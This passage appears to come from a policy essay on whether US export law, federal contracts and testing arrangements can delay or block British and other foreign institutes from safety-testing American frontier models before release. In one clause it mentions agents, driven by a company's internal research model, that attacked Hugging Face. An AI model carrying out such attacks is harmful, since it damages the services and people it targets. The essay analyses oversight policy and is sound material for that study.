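Export law may not cover remote use of a model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department does not already have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that a user types a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

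The government's best reply is that enough answers can reveal the technology. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The objection is that export rules have usually applied only when someone hands over the technology itself, not when someone could copy it with great effort.

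Sharing a model's weights is different from allowing tests over the internet, because anyone who has the weights can run and modify the entire model. Giving them to a foreign government would very probably count as an export. A foreign institute could examine the model more deeply with the weights, but the Commerce Department would have a much stronger legal basis for stopping the transfer. The US government's power to interfere with testing over the internet is doubtful.

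Moving the tests to California would not help much, because the June letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A British researcher in San Francisco would still have needed a licence.

Even a legally weak order can work for a few weeks, which may be all the government needs. A developer that goes to court could spend months on the case while earning nothing from its model. In June a customer sued, while Anthropic sought a settlement. Commerce could also replace private letters with a published rule on which capabilities require a licence. That would give its power a stronger legal basis, but an allied institute could at least apply for permission before it needed a model.

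#### Contracts

Trump's June memorandum on AI contracts already uses the government's buying power. An agency could go further and contractually bar a company from giving foreign testers access to a new model until American testers have finished. The agency would not need to rely on export law, because the company would have agreed to the condition.

The supply chain label is a harsher version of the same pressure, and a developer might give up a foreign testing agreement to avoid it. States can offset a little of the commercial damage. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* reports that Newsom signed a deal making Claude the first generative AI platform available across California's state agencies and local governments. The deal may help Anthropic's finances, but California cannot give the company permission to export a model.

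#### Testing agreements

The federal government can also delay foreign testers without refusing them access, by testing models first. If a company planned to release a model on 1 May, American testers might receive it on 1 April under the June order's 30-day scheme. If they took 25 days and the British institute had to wait for them to finish, it would have five days to look for dangers that can take weeks to find.

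The company could start earlier or postpone the release, but either way it would lose time to its competitors. It would be better for both governments to test at the same time. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom already includes plans for CAISI and the British institute to work on common methods and exchange staff. Joint tests would be a natural next step, although they would make Britain's access depend even more openly on Washington.

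### Making the access more secure

A testing agreement gives a foreign government technical knowledge that neither a state law nor a public declaration can. California's SB 53 produces short descriptions of incidents, while British testers can watch a model misbehave and tell its developer before the model is released. They can also use what they learn to test models from other countries, including Chinese ones that no American agreement covers. For a government that mainly fears a new model's hacking or biological abilities, this knowledge is probably the most useful thing an American company can provide.

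The company chooses which models to share and with which governments. Britain can offer a well-funded institute and years of experience in return, but Norway or Sierra Leone would find it harder to persuade a developer to spend its engineers' time on them. None of the three British memoranda mentions models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A developer could therefore keep its most dangerous system out of the tests and still claim to be cooperating fully.

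Britain could reduce this problem by making tests a legal condition of selling a model in the country. The institute would then depend less on developers' goodwill. The law would not cover models that developers use only internally, and Trump might respond to it as he has to Britain's digital tax.

The University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would address the weakness exposed in June and September, because only the US government can promise not to interfere. But such guarantees would require negotiating with Washington, which a government looking for a substitute partner was hoping to avoid. A narrow guarantee may still be possible under this administration, which remains in the international testing network and seems to have backed down over Britain within weeks. In June, Lutnick named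 trusted partners who could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and he could put the testing institutes of allied governments on a similar list in advance.

Even without Washington's consent, each company could promise to tell the British institute within a day if a federal official asks the company to withhold a model, as long as the law allows it to say so. British ministers could then raise the matter with the White House before the model's release.
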